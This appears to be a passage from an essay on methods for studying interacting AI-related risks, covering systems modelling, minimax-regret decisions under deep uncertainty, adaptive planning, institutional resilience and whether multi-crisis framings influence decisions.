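A researcher who accepts that risks interact needs a way to study the interactions. One way is systems modelling, in which she lists the quantities that matter, such as the number of attacks or trained staff, works out which affect which, and estimates how strongly.

Even a very small model can be informative. Suppose a hospital's staff can repair 100 software flaws a week. If AI tools find 90 new ones a week, the staff keep up. If the tools find 110, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year. An increase of about a fifth in new flaws turns a stable situation into a steadily worsening one. Tired staff might then work more slowly and add to the backlog, or the hospital might hire more people and reduce it. To build the model, the researcher has to consider both possibilities and decide what to measure.

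The main danger is that a model built from guesses looks more reliable than it is. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* begins with Carl Sagan's view that predictions of apocalypse need a higher standard of evidence than other claims. This standard should apply to a diagram of fifty interacting risks as much as to a single estimate of AI risk.

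For many questions about AI, nobody can estimate the probabilities well. Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for such cases. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, instead of first predicting one, and look for the conditions in which the option fails. In the following invented example, a funder chooses between three programmes, and higher numbers are better.

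| Programme | AI advances quickly | AI advances slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls on AI companies | 10 | 3 |
| Long-term reform of institutions | 1 | 9 |
| A mixture of both | 7 | 7 |

A cautious funder could choose the programme with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a programme's score and the best score available. Emergency controls have a regret of 6 if AI advances slowly, because they score 3 and the best programme scores 9. Institutional reform has a regret of 9 if AI advances quickly. The mixture's regret is never more than 3, so this funder would choose it.

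The funder could also ask how confident they would have to be to choose differently. On average, the emergency controls do better than the mixture only if the chance of fast progress is above 57%, and institutional reform does better only if the chance is below 25%. People who put the chance at 30% and at 50% can therefore agree on the mixture without agreeing on AI timelines. Finding these thresholds is a more useful response to the complaint that cultural change is too slow than more forecasting would be.

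Plans can also include rules for changing course. London's plan for flood defences on the Thames estuary runs to the end of the century and sets out alternative sequences of defences. Planners monitor the sea level and other signs to decide when to switch from one sequence to another. OpenAI has a simple rule of this kind, which requires it to slow development if a model might have critical cyber capabilities.

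These methods still require judgement. The funder had to invent the scores, and might have left out the future that actually happens. A mixture can also be the worst choice, for example if half an inspection system catches nobody. But the methods avoid a problem that Cremer and Kemp see in expected-value calculations about existential risk, where a tiny and very uncertain probability, multiplied by an enormous number of future people, can outweigh everything else.

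Complexity science, the study of systems whose many parts adapt to one another, has produced more general advice. In *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance*, Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler (2025) argue that institutions governing AI should be resilient, meaning able to absorb shocks, adapt and reorganise without losing their essential functions. They recommend modular institutions, in which one part can fail or change without disabling the rest, and rules that regulators revise as they learn.

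For a legislator, this might mean putting technical thresholds in regulations that an agency can update each year, and leaving only the basic duties in the law itself. That is sensible for a technology that changes so quickly, but the agency could also easily weaken a rule when a company complains. Ilcic and colleagues' approach is conceptual, so it still needs testing on real institutions. Resilience isn't always good, either. The authoritarian attractor is frightening because a dictatorship can be resilient enough to survive every protest.

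### Can a framing change a decision?

Some scholars already use a multi-crisis framing to argue about what people should work on. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Bird (2025) addresses engineers who build language technology. He argues that crises of ecology, meaning and language are converging into a metacrisis, and that "Big AI" is making all of them worse. He wants engineers to design technology for human flourishing on a living planet. His "metacrisis" is closer to what other writers call a polycrisis, because he describes crises that converge.

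An engineer could take Bird's advice and leave a large AI company to work on tools for endangered languages. But she might have done the same just because she cared about those languages. The framing would have made the difference only if seeing the three crises as connected persuaded her when none of them would have separately.

Framings could also influence governments. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev examine how competing narratives about AI risk shape governance decisions. They compare the narratives of people who warn of catastrophe from highly capable AI, "accelerationists" who want to unleash the technology, and critical scholars who focus on the present. None of these is a multi-crisis framing, but if they affect what regulators do, a multi-crisis framing might too.

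It is hard to tell whether a story caused a decision or only justified it. A minister who already wants fewer rules may repeat the accelerationists' story because it suits her. A funder could test whether a map of the links between AI and other risks influences reviewers by randomly splitting them into two groups, giving both the same research proposals, and giving only one group the map. If the groups ranked the proposals differently, the map would have influenced them. Finding out whether it had improved their choices would take much longer, because the funder would have to wait to see which projects proved useful.
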